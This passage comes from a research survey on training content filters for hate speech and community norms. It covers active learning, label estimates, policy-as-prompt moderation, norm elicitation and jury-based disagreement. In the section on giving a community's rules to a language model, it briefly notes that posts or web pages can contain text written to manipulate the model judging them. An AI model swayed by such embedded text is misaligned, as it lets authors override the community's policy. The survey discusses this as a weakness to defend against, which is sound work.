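Suppose two classifiers both give "Go back where you came from" a score of 0.5. They may have learned from many similar posts that about half of annotators call them hateful, while the other half want to know who is speaking to whom. If the classifiers instead give a post with a new coded term scores of 0.05 and 0.95, the labels collected so far fit both scores, and labeling a few more posts that use the term could show which classifier is right.

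Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, call the irreducible part of uncertainty aleatoric and the reducible part epistemic, and argue that active learning should look for the epistemic part. Averaging the two classifiers' scores hides the difference, because the average is 0.5 for both posts.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give a formula that separates them:

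I(y; θ | x, D) = H(y | x, D) − E[H(y | x, θ)]

Here x is the text, y is its unknown label, D is the set of labels collected so far and θ denotes the parameters of one possible classifier. The first term is the entropy of the classifiers' averaged score, and the second is the average of their separate entropies. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, or how much we expect to learn from the label about which classifier is right.

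| Scores | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Mutual information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

An ordinary entropy rule ranks the two posts equally. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which such a rule kept selecting noisy cases, where even a perfect classifier would be uncertain. The mutual-information rule selects the second post rather than the first.

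More labels can settle a disagreement between two classifiers because each label is evidence against one of them. If both classifiers already predict that people will be split on a post, another label only adds a vote to that split. More information about the post, such as the thread it came from, would help instead.

The formula works well only if the committee's classifiers differ enough to disagree on texts that none of them can judge reliably. Two classifiers that have never processed any Amharic may both give an Amharic post 0.5, and because the scores match, the formula will rate the post as uninformative.

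Disagreement between people can also be worth learning. In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) trained a model with a separate output for each annotator and used all the outputs to choose which texts people should judge. They tested it on tweets about Brexit and posts from the social network Gab. The model predicted the majority's verdict about as well as the best ordinary model, and was much better at predicting which texts would divide the annotators.

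Performance levelled off after about 30% of the available labels. By then, one rule had reached an F1 score of 52.3, compared with 55.8 for training on all the labels. The method needs the same annotators to stay long enough to label many texts each, and its predictions may not hold for other people.

### How many labels it saves

Most experiments simulate active learning. Researchers take a dataset that people have already labelled, hide the labels and reveal each one only when the rule selects that text. *Is More Data Better?* (Kirk, Vidgen and Hale, 2022) did this with Wikipedia comments and tweets. It used pools of 20,000 texts in which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive, and selected 50 uncertain texts at a time.

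A small pretrained language model needed between 170 and 300 labels to reach 90% of the F1 score it achieved with all 20,000. On Wikipedia comments, 5% of which were abusive, active learning with at most 2,000 labels scored 0.855, compared with 0.807 for training on the full dataset. This is probably because uncertainty sampling kept picking abusive comments, which made the training data more balanced between abusive and harmless ones.

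Most of the reduction from 20,000 labels to a few hundred came from pretraining, which had already taught the model a great deal about language. Active learning contributed less. In the Wikipedia pools with 10% and 5% abuse, random selection needed only 100–150 more labels to match its performance. The abuse in both datasets was also mostly explicit, which makes it easier to learn from a few examples. Even in the pool with the least abuse, abuse was about 300 times as common as hateful threats were in OpenAI's traffic.

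Kirk and colleagues treat every label as equally demanding, although texts that are hard to classify automatically may also take people longer to judge and upset them more. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, users of active learning most often named difficult cases as an obstacle.

OpenAI tested its system on real traffic. Its selection method combines prompts chosen at random, prompts that score above a threshold for some kind of harm, and prompts with scores closest to 0.5. OpenAI started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds of about 2,000 labels each, once with this method and once with random selection.

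| Category | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |

At these rates, 6,000 labels would include about 2 hateful threats with random selection and 40 with active learning. Two examples are too few to train on, and even 40 is a small number. The classifier improved more with active learning in every category, and Markov and colleagues report gains of up to tenfold for rare categories. They compared only the whole mixture with random selection, so we don't know how much each stream contributed. They did not try diversity rules, because of the computation these require.

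The biggest gains thus seem to come where harm is rarest, and a different experiment fits this pattern. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) set out to build a dataset that did not depend on a word list. Many earlier datasets contained only tweets with known hate words, so nobody could use them to test how well a classifier detects hate speech without such words.

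The researchers began with a random sample of tweets. They trained five kinds of classifier on five existing datasets, kept the tweets that at least one classifier scored above a threshold, and had people label a random selection of those. About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from the list, there were 14.6 that didn't, so searching by word list would have missed roughly one hateful tweet in eight.

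Classifiers did badly on those tweets. The best one, based on the language model BERT, had an F1 score of 47.8% on hateful tweets with listed words and 26.7% on hateful tweets without them. The second score is based on only 15 tweets, of which the classifier caught four. Since most of the earlier datasets came from word searches, the selection probably still missed some kinds of polite hate speech.

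Rahman and colleagues then used the finished dataset to simulate active learning, starting from five hateful and five other tweets. Picking the tweets most likely to be hateful worked better than uncertainty sampling, especially with few labels. It found about 80% of the hateful tweets by the time people had judged half of the dataset. Random selection would have found about half, so the gain was a factor of 1.6, far smaller than OpenAI's. The dataset already contained a lot of hate speech, which left less room to improve on random selection.

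### Language models as annotators

A language model can now label thousands of texts for a few dollars, so choosing them carefully may no longer be worthwhile. Hakimi and colleagues studied hostility to immigrants in German comments on the TikTok accounts of political parties. They first used Meta's Llama 3.3 to discard comments that were not about immigration, which left 25,974 of 277,902. They then compared random selection with selection by entropy, mutual information and two diversity rules, using up to 530 labels from either crowdworkers or a language model.

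No rule reliably beat random selection. Entropy came closest, with an F1 score that averaged about 0.01 higher over the course of training with one of the classifiers. The prefiltering may explain this, because GPT-5.2 judged about 22% of the remaining comments hostile, so even random batches contained plenty of hostile examples. The result does not show that active learning would fail on unfiltered web text.

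Labelling the whole filtered pool with GPT-5.2 was cheaper than carefully choosing texts for crowdworkers to label. GPT-5.2's labels cost $28, plus about $6 for the prefiltering, while 3,800 labels from crowdworkers cost $316. Of four small classifiers, three performed better when trained on GPT-5.2's labels. The largest gain was from 0.726 to 0.771, and the fourth classifier fell from 0.740 to 0.718. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) cites research in which small models trained on a few hundred labels from a language model outperformed that language model.

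Labels from a model also carry its mistakes. GPT-5.2 labelled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and the other model, Qwen3.5, was worse. Labelling another 20,000 comments with the same model would add more of the same errors. Classifiers trained on model labels were also more often highly confident when they were wrong, and an uncertainty rule would not send those texts to people. With human labels, 2–14% of errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 11–30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% with Qwen3.5's.

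The comparison also relied on crowdworkers, who labelled the 1,200 comments that Hakimi and colleagues used to tune and test the classifiers. Without their labels, nobody would have noticed the problem with border control.

Google has tried to have people judge only the difficult cases. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises the method. A language model first labels a large pool of texts. Software then groups similar texts and looks for places where those labelled harmful overlap with those labelled harmless. Experts judge these confusing cases, developers retrain the model on their answers, and the cycle repeats until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving. The 10,000-fold figure is the largest reduction in training data, not a typical one.

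Another approach starts from harmful examples and searches for similar ones. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect adverts that become offensive next to a particular search, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" beside a search for an eight-year-old's graduation dress. Such pairs are very rare, so they linked adverts with similar images or landing pages and spread the "offensive" label from known examples to their neighbours. People then checked several thousand borderline cases. A large model trained on the results labelled billions of examples to train a small, fast one.

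In a live test, the small model cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80%, according to another Google model. The judging model had agreed with a panel of experts more often than individual specialists did on a set of hard cases, but the 80% figure is still a model's estimate.

Grouping similar texts can also reduce the number that a language model has to review. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024) cluster similar adverts, have a language model review one from each cluster, and apply its verdict to the rest. This suits adverts, which often come in near-identical versions. It would be risky for hate speech, because a racist post and a news report that quotes it may end up in the same cluster.

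### Blind spots in the selected texts

Active learning depends on its seed set, the labelled texts that the classifier first learns from, so choosing the seed at random usually fails when the harm is rare. If 0.017% of texts are hateful threats, a random set of 20 will contain none 99.7% of the time. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments on Wikipedia comments, 5% of which were abusive, random seeds failed in every run because the classifier had no abusive examples to learn from.

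They therefore used a list of 652 keywords to find the first examples. Their rule, which required more than 5% of a text's words to be on the list, missed 71.8% of the abusive Wikipedia comments. A classifier that starts with the 28.2% it found learns that abuse contains swear words. It may then give "Go back where you came from" a score of 0.02, or 0.14 bits of entropy, and the loop will keep selecting texts with swearing for people to judge.

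The remedy is to build the seed set from several sources. Members of the groups a filter should protect can supply examples they have encountered or write new ones. OpenAI had GPT-3 write its first examples of self-harm and graphic violence, varying the narrator, the writing style and the type of text. However, artificial examples may be less varied than real ones. When OpenAI later added a large amount of unchecked synthetic text to a good set of human-labeled examples, the classifier got worse.

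Even with a good seed set, a classifier can make confident errors, and people will never correct them if an uncertainty rule selects only texts with scores near 0.5. OpenAI found that an early classifier gave the phrase "black women" a high score for hate. OpenAI eventually added 69,000 artificial sentences to the training data, in which the same insult applied either to a group of people or to an object such as a "black blanket". Average precision for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

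A random sample of texts catches some confident errors, but few when the harm is rare. A thousand random prompts from OpenAI's traffic would be unlikely to contain even one hateful threat. In *An Active Learning Framework for Inclusive Generation by Large Language Models*, Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) recommend taking texts from every cluster, so that a group the model is confidently wrong about still gets some attention. Their experiments were on writing replies to hate speech, not detecting it.

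Developers can also have people review texts that have received conflicting judgements. OpenAI periodically splits its labelled data in two, trains a model on each half and uses it to check the other half's labels. Auditors then review a sample of the mismatches. If more than 30% of that sample is mislabelled, annotators relabel all the mismatches. Kumar and colleagues have experts review texts that annotators called offensive but a classifier confidently judged acceptable. Both checks work only on texts that someone has already labelled. For unlabelled texts, a developer could compare two very different models and send people the texts on which both are confident but give opposite answers.

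Developers also cannot use the selected texts to estimate how common a harm is. About 40% of the texts that OpenAI selected were undesirable, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Precision measured on the selected texts would be far too high, because precision falls when harmful texts are rarer.

One solution is to keep a random sample for measurement only. Another is to select texts with known probabilities and correct for them afterwards. If text i had a probability πᵢ of selection, and yᵢ is 1 if people judged it hateful and 0 if not, then the estimated share of hateful texts in a pool of N is

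(1/N) Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

with the sum running over the labelled texts. Each one counts for all the similar texts that people did not read. The method fails if some texts had no chance of selection, as when a rule takes only the top scores.

Suppose a developer has a pool of a million texts and labels 1,000 from each end of the scale:

| | Score above 0.5 | Score of 0.5 or below |
|---|---:|---:|
| Texts in the pool | 10,000 | 990,000 |
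| Texts labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hateful texts found | 300 | 1 |
| Estimated hateful texts in the pool | 3,000 | 990 |

Of the labelled texts, 15% are hateful, but only an estimated 0.4% of the pool is (3,990 in a million). A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have 30% precision and an estimated 75% recall.

The recall figure depends almost entirely on the one hateful text in the right-hand column. If annotators had happened to find none there, the estimate would be 100%, and if they had found two, it would be 60%. To measure what a filter misses, a developer has to have annotators judge mostly low-scoring texts, although nearly all of these will be harmless.

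## How users can state their norms: examples, rules and written policies

Active learning can select which texts people judge, but each judgment is only a yes or a no without a reason, so a classifier must infer the reason from many examples. People can also convey a norm by writing rules, describing it in ordinary language or answering questions, and developers can try to learn it from how a community behaves.

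Suppose a forum for people with long-term illnesses allows blunt talk about bodies but not mockery of patients. Its members might judge these posts as follows:

| Post | Members' decision |
|---|---|
| "My wound smells like rotting meat. Is that normal?" | Keep |
| "At 150 kilos, your knees will go on hurting." | Keep |
| "Ward 6 smells like rotting meat. Somebody hose the patients down." | Remove |
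| "Poor lamb, I'm sure the chair was badly made." (a reply to someone whose chair broke) | Remove |
| "I broke another clinic chair. They should charge me rent." | Undecided |

The last post is undecided because the norm doesn't cover patients who mock themselves.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, describe all these methods as attempts to solve one problem. A person has a norm f, which gives a decision for every text. She supplies some description s of it, and a program turns the description into a filter f̂(s). A good method keeps this quantity low, on average across people:

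α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

C is the effort of supplying the description, A measures how far the filter's decisions differ from the person's, and α and β set how much each matters.

| Method | What people supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | "Keep" or "remove" for each of many posts | A classifier that scores new posts |
| Rules | Lists of words and ways to combine them | A program that removes matching posts |
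| Written policy | A description, perhaps with examples | Instructions that a language model applies |
| Answering questions | Replies to a language model's questions | A transcript that the model uses to judge posts |
| Behaviour | Votes, replies and posts that stay up | A model of what the community usually accepts |
| Public deliberation | Proposed principles and votes on them | A list of principles with broad support |

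### Where labels, rules and policies lose meaning

A label doesn't record the reason for a decision. If members keep the post about the wound and remove the one about Ward 6, a classifier may learn that ridicule is unwelcome, or just that posts about wards are unwelcome. More labels can rule out the wrong explanation, but only if they include one for a harmless post about a ward.

A rule makes the reason for removing a post explicit, but can express it only through the words the post contains. For example, members could write a rule that removes any post containing "rotting meat" together with "patient" or "ward", unless it also contains "my". This rule would handle both of those posts correctly. But it would wrongly remove a nurse's advice that a patient whose wound smells like rotting meat needs antibiotics, and it would miss the sarcastic reply about the chair.

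A written policy can state the norm directly: "Keep frank descriptions of symptoms, weight and smells. Remove posts that ridicule patients." Its effect depends on how a language model interprets "frank" and "ridicule", which may not match how members use those words. The policy doesn't mention self-mockery, so the model will decide whether to remove it, and nobody may notice that the members never decided. The model also needs to see the thread to recognise the reply about the chair as mockery.

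### An experiment with all three methods

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared labelling, rules and prompts in an experiment with 37 people who had no programming experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants imagined they had posted YouTube videos about gun control and wanted to remove comments they personally found unwelcome.

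The 800 comments came from three videos by The Young Turks, a left-leaning news channel. The researchers selected the comments so that Perspective API rated nearly half as toxic. Each participant first labelled 100 comments as a personal test set, marking 35 for removal on average. On half of the comments, no more than 75% of participants agreed about the label.

Participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. The labelling tool used uncertainty sampling to choose comments for them to label, and trained a simple classifier on the labels. The rule tool let them combine word lists, and it suggested similar phrases and alternative spellings. In the prompt tool, they described unwanted comments to a 2023 version of GPT-4 and could add examples.

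The table shows the average differences between the finished filters, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompts minus labels | +7.4 | +20.5 | +14.1 |
| Prompts minus rules | −2.3 | +23.2 | +10.5 |
| Rules minus labels | +9.7 | −2.7 | +3.6 |

Prompts had significantly higher recall and F1 than labels and rules, and rules had significantly higher precision than labels. The remaining differences could be due to chance.

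All three methods made almost the same share of correct decisions, which makes the advantage of prompts look smaller. Of every 100 comments, 35 were unwanted, so the higher recall of prompts means they caught about eight more of these than rules did. Since overall accuracy was almost the same, prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that participants wanted to keep. Some participants would accept this trade, including one who said that a feed has plenty of other content to replace a lost post, but another worried about ending up in an echo chamber.

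Prompts were the fastest way to get a working filter. On average, prompt-based filters reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes. Participants read 53 comments with the prompt tool, compared with 133 when labelling and 127 when writing rules, which matters to people who want to avoid reading abuse.

Participants found different methods easiest to start with, depending on what they wanted to remove. Those with clear, general preferences found prompts easiest, and those who wanted to avoid a particular topic or event preferred rules. People who recognised unwelcome comments but couldn't describe them preferred labelling, which participants also rated as the least demanding and least frustrating method. The health forum's norm is clear enough for a prompt, but labelling some examples might help members work out what they think about self-mockery.

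No method was easy to refine. Participants who wrote descriptions tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment instead of narrowing their existing descriptions, and precision stopped improving. The rule tool showed which phrase had caused a mistake, but removing the phrase could let unwanted comments through. Participants who used labels had no direct way to correct a particular error.

GPT-4 had trouble judging differences of degree, such as between a mild insult and a serious attack. One participant's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and another's kept comments that the participant had pasted into the prompt as examples of what to remove. Many participants responded by writing word lists or adding more examples, in effect putting rules and labels inside a prompt.

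The other methods might have done better in a longer experiment. Prompts led rules by 15.5 F1 points after five minutes, but by 10.5 after fifteen. In the time they had, participants labelled fewer comments than a small language model needed in the simulations by Kirk, Vidgen and Hale. But current language models follow detailed instructions much better than the 2023 model did. Participants had no clear favourite when they ranked the tools for real use.

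### Giving a community's rules to a language model

Some models now accept a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, reads a developer's policy and returns a decision with an explanation. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach policy-as-prompt. Its main attraction is that a community can change a norm by editing a sentence, without retraining a model.

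They argue that the approach has two kinds of weakness, but report no experiment of their own. The first is technical. A language model may not follow its instructions reliably, and it gives priority to instructions from the company that built it. If that company has told the model to discourage harsh remarks about weight, the forum's permission for blunt talk may have little effect. People can also write posts to manipulate the model's decision.

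The second weakness is the effect on how communities govern themselves. Volunteer moderators discuss hard cases, hear appeals and revise their rules as a result. If a model makes the decisions, members may lose the experience that helps them do this well. They may also start rewriting their rules in terms the model handles easily, so the technology shapes the norms. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human moderators, because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision.

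A defender could answer that many communities have too few volunteers to discuss every post, and that a model could leave them more time for hard cases. In corpus filtering, people can't review every decision, and appeals are rare because authors don't know that a filter has dropped a copy of their post. Developers could still let communities review a sample of decisions and the wording of the policy. The technical objection applies fully to corpus filters, since a web page can contain text written to influence the model that judges it.

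Another option is to feed the rules into a trained classifier. *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation* (Xin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 20 Reddit communities about fashion and gaming. The software grouped the rules into topics and represented each topic by its ten most typical words. For each post, a classifier combined the text with every topic and gave more weight to the topics most similar to the post. Xin and colleagues report that adding the rules substantially improved performance.

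The representation of a topic k is a weighted sum of the representations of its words:

hₖ = Σ pᵢeᵢ

Here eᵢ represents word i and pᵢ is its weight. A sum ignores word order, so "allow blunt talk, forbid mockery" and "forbid blunt talk, allow mockery" would give the same result. Rules in this form can indicate what a community cares about but not reliably what it permits, so the classifier would have to use moderators' past decisions to learn which rule the forum meant.

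### Letting the model ask questions

People often forget to mention exceptions when they write a policy. To find these gaps, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences, a method they call generative active task elicitation. They tried invented examples to judge, yes-or-no questions and open-ended questions. GPT-4 based each new question on the earlier answers and then used the transcript to predict the person's decisions on new cases.

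A language model might generate a question for members of a health forum, such as "May patients make jokes about their own weight?" If members say yes, the next question could be whether other patients may join in. Ordinary active learning can raise such a question only if the pool of collected posts includes a suitable one, while a language model can generate a new post as an example.

The experiment had 388 participants, each of whom spent up to five minutes on one method. The tasks were recommending news articles, deciding when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. The researchers measured the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each participant's actual answer, and how quickly that probability rose during the interview.

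Interviews did better than prompts written by participants in 6 of 10 comparisons of final performance, and in 7 of 10 when speed counted too. Yes-or-no questions beat written prompts in every comparison, though the bread task had too few participants to rule out chance. For news articles, interviews significantly outperformed labelling, whether or not the labelling used active learning. Participants found interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less demanding.

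Written prompts slightly worsened predictions about email addresses, possibly by chance. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People can state a norm sincerely and still decide differently when they see a specific case, so filter developers should test any policy on examples.

None of the tasks involved moderation, and a five-minute interview may miss exceptions that only come up after months on a forum. A model's questions could also influence the answers, although Li and colleagues found no sign that the interviews changed people's later judgments. In a separate test, they replaced the real participants with invented people played by GPT-4. It imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on the morality of stealing bread, so developers shouldn't assume that a model can answer moral questions for a community.

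### Inferring norms from votes

Communities also express their norms through what they already do, without extra effort. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recognise which comments a community values. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, such as r/AskHistorians and r/legaladvice. Half scored in the top 5% for their community, and the other half below the 70th percentile.

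The main measure was the probability that a model ranks a highly rated comment above a low-rated one, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Method | Score |
|---|---:|
| Ranking comments by how non-toxic they are | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini with its best prompt | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o with a community description and the preceding comment | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained on votes, with the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained on votes from all 15 communities | 0.73 |
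| ModernBERT, trained separately for each community | 0.74 |

With basic prompts, the language models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities valued. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often treated short comments as lazy, penalised swearing and misread in-jokes. A model that makes these mistakes might remove blunt posts from the health forum even if the forum's policy allowed them.

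The comparison is a little unfair to the prompted models, because they output only yes or no, while ModernBERT gave a score that could rank comments more finely. But Gemma also output a single label and still did better than GPT-4o, so training on votes seems to help. Training ModernBERT on each community separately added only 0.01, although Goyal and colleagues emphasise the value of doing this. Most of ModernBERT's advantage came from learning what Reddit users in these communities tend to like.

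The prompts described each community briefly or gave three examples, so the results don't show how well a model would follow a carefully written policy. The newest model tested, GPT-5-mini, is also much less capable than today's best models.

Votes are an imperfect record of norms. Early comments get more votes than late ones, and people tend to vote the way others already have. If a cruel joke on the health forum is popular and a question about wound dressings gets no votes, a filter trained on these votes would keep the joke and remove the question.

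### Inferring norms from accepted posts

Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, use a different signal, which is how closely a reply resembles those a community usually accepts. Their software represents each text as a point in space, with similar texts close together. For a new post h, it finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and collects the replies to them. It then estimates how crowded the space is around a candidate reply x:

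log p(x | h) ∝ log [(1/n) Σ K(x, xⱼ)]

The xⱼ are the n earlier replies, and K is larger for replies closer to x. A high value means the candidate resembles what people usually say in that situation. Using similar posts matters because a frank remark about weight may be normal in a thread about knee pain but cruel in one about a wedding dress.

In tests on pairs of Reddit replies with different numbers of votes, the method picked the more popular reply in 57–72% of pairs, depending on the community, compared with 65–80% for a model trained on people's preferences. However, the method learned from both popular and unpopular replies, so it measured how typical a reply was. An unusual but welcome post, such as the first description of a rare symptom, could score badly.

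The method is meant for communities where asking members to label posts could do harm. Gerard and Volkova applied it to support groups for people with eating disorders, whose members might find it distressing to judge hundreds of posts about food and weight. They trained a small language model to write replies like those the groups accepted. Three other language models judged its replies, after experts had checked a sample of such judgments.

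The judges preferred these replies to those of an untrained model in 72–76% of comparisons. The advantage over a model simply trained on the groups' posts was small, with the judges preferring these replies in 57.6% of comparisons for specialist forums and 56.9% for Twitter. For Reddit, the paper gives both 53.8% and 58.8%.

A developer could use the same score as a filter by removing posts below a threshold, but the experiments didn't test this. The method would copy any harmful advice or misinformation that a group tolerates. In an eating disorder group, that could include tips for extreme fasting.

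Behavioural data also leaves out people who rarely post and those who have left. If patients quit the health forum because of mockery, the remaining posts would make mockery look more acceptable than it was to the original members. A coordinated group could also shift the apparent norm by posting and voting together. Gerard and Volkova therefore advise against using the method across a whole platform, or in communities that are small, polarised or changing quickly.

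### Tools for people targeted by hate speech

A person who receives abuse may need protection that the rest of the community doesn't. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech what they would want from a personal filter on an app like Instagram. The activists answered three rounds of questions. In later rounds, they saw the group's earlier ratings and could consider features others had suggested.

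All 40 participants thought it important to have such a filter for comments in general, and 85% wanted one for direct messages. For comments, their top priority was choosing whether the app removes detected hate speech, blurs it, puts it behind a warning or saves it for later review. Their next priorities were filtering by words and being able to reverse the filter's decisions. In the second round, 94.9% rated word filters for comments as important, compared with 71.8% for filters that detect an aggressive tone.

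The highest-ranked feature for the home feed was telling hate speech apart from replies that oppose it. Activists have good reason to want this, because a crude filter could hide posts that defend them.

The tool was imaginary, so the survey shows what this group wanted but doesn't test whether the features would work. Most participants came from left-wing, environmental or LGBTQIA+ movements, and other targets of abuse may have different priorities.

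The wish to review and reverse decisions could also apply to corpus filtering. Developers could set flagged texts aside instead of destroying them, and let affected communities check a sample before training starts. Personal preferences apply less well, because all of a model's users share the same training corpus. For example, a woman who blocks the word "fat" in her own messages probably doesn't want developers to delete every page that contains it.

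### Principles for everyone

Some norms have to apply to all users of a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to help write such norms for a chatbot. The group was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and can add their own.

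They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates as well as unclear, hateful and irrelevant statements, leaving 275. Software then divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The score for a statement s was the product of the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

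GAC stands for group-aware consensus. Suppose group A has twice as many members as group B, and 98% of group A but only 40% of group B support a statement. Nearly 79% of all participants support it, but its GAC score is 0.39. The lowest score among the selected statements was about 0.72, so this one would not have been selected.

The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for training a model to choose between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A ban on mocking patients could become "Choose the response that mocks patients least", but the format doesn't suit permission to be blunt, because "Choose the bluntest response" would require bluntness when the forum only allows it.

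About half the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and found that the two performed equally well in language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

These results don't show how closely the model followed the public's principles, and the researchers had no direct way to measure this. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle.

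*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this by requiring strong support for a statement in both groups. But the groups are based on how people vote, so a minority spread across both has no veto. For example, patients could be such a minority, and if most people agreed that a chatbot should never comment on anyone's weight, the principle could pass even though many patients want frank advice.

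The exercise also covered only how a chatbot should answer. People who don't want a chatbot to mock patients may still want examples of such mockery in its training text, so a vote on filtering that text would need separate questions.

### How well these methods suit each harm

Examples, rules and written policies suit hate speech best, because the people it targets are often the first to recognise a new coded insult and can explain when a slur is being used in a friendly way. A written policy with labelled examples seems the most promising combination, since the policy gives the reason for a decision and the examples show how users apply it.

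Users also have expectations about where their personal information will go. A written policy can express these by naming the sender, the recipient and the purpose, which a keep-or-remove label on a single post cannot do. For example, forum members might say that they welcome discussion of a diagnosis among themselves but don't want it in a public training corpus. Their behaviour would be misleading here, because leaving a post up shows only that they accept it on the forum. Members also cannot consent for other people, such as a sister whose illness one of them describes. None of these experiments tested privacy norms, so it is unclear how accurately people can describe them or how well a filter would apply them.

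Users' views have a more limited role in filtering misinformation, because votes cannot establish facts. One participant in the experiment by Wang and colleagues wanted to remove "obvious disinformation" about Portland, Oregon, but the filter's decisions did not match the participant's idea of what was obvious. Better instructions could have conveyed that idea, but they would not have shown that it was correct. Votes can be evidence of truth when voters know the subject. On r/AskHistorians, for example, GPT-4o sometimes overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or too simple for the experts there. In a less informed community, votes could favour a popular myth.

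Users can still decide how a filter should treat doubtful claims. The health forum could require a source for any advice about doses, and its members could choose whether the filter deletes unsourced advice or adds a warning.

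## Disagreement, changing norms and updating the filter

People judging the same text often disagree, and a community's view of it may change later. A filter still has to make one decision about each text.

Suppose ten people judge a post that says only "Go back where you came from." Three of them are immigrants, and all three call it hateful. The other seven call it rude but acceptable.

The usual method is a majority vote, which labels the post "not hateful". The vote discards the three objections before training starts, so the classifier learns from the same label as if nobody had objected. Asking a thousand people instead of ten wouldn't help if immigrants were still outnumbered.

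A developer can instead keep all the labels and train the classifier to predict the share of people who will object, which is 30% for this post. The filter then removes the post if its threshold is 0.25 and keeps it if the threshold is 0.5. However, a post that happened to annoy three people with nothing in common would get the same score, so the 0.25 threshold would remove both.

With a jury, the developer decides how many seats each group gets. The jurors in the table are assumed to vote as their group did in the example.

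| Method | Share objecting | Decision |
|---|---:|---|
| Majority vote | 3 of 10 | Keep |
| Spread of labels, threshold 0.5 | 30% | Keep |
| Spread of labels, threshold 0.25 | 30% | Remove |
| Jury of 12 with 4 immigrants | 4 of 12 | Keep |
| Jury of 12 with 7 immigrants | 7 of 12 | Remove |

A developer who uses a jury has to say whose objections count and how much, which a majority vote settles without anyone noticing. The jury's verdict still doesn't establish who is right.

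### Predicting a jury's verdict

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a system that predicts how a chosen jury would vote. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters also gave details such as their gender, race and politics. Two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic at all.

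The juries are simulated. A model predicts the score each rater would give a new comment, based on the comment, the rater's groups and that person's earlier ratings. Software then draws 100 juries with the chosen composition, averages the predicted scores within each one and takes the median of those averages. A few badly predicted jurors have little effect on the result, but the method cannot correct a model that misjudges a whole group.

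An average rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, so the result depends on how strongly people object as well as how many do. If the three immigrants rated the post 4 and the other seven people rated it 0, the average would be 1.2. The filter would then remove the post, even though the ten people are the same and only the question they were asked has changed.

An ordinary classifier's predictions of individual raters' ratings were off by an average of 0.90 points. Adding information about the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about each person reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from differences between individuals, which is a reason not to treat members of the same group, such as immigrants, as interchangeable. The error fell especially far for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65.

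Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries and could analyse 16 of the results. The share of non-white people on the moderators' juries was 2.9 times their share among the dataset's raters. The juries changed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on more divisive comments. The experiment doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because the moderators' communities did not judge them.

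Developers can also change the jury to suit the comment. In one example from the paper, six seats go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo". But this rule has the same weakness as a word list. "Go back where you came from" doesn't mention a group, so software could not determine from the words alone that immigrants should be on the jury.

People may also dispute who the targeted group is. In the Shorenstein Center's *Ethical Scaling* (2022), an Indian fact-checker describes a right-wing group outnumbered in the state of Kerala and often attacked online by members of the communist party. The fact-checker asks whether the attacks therefore count as speech against a minority. A developer would have to answer that question before allocating seats.

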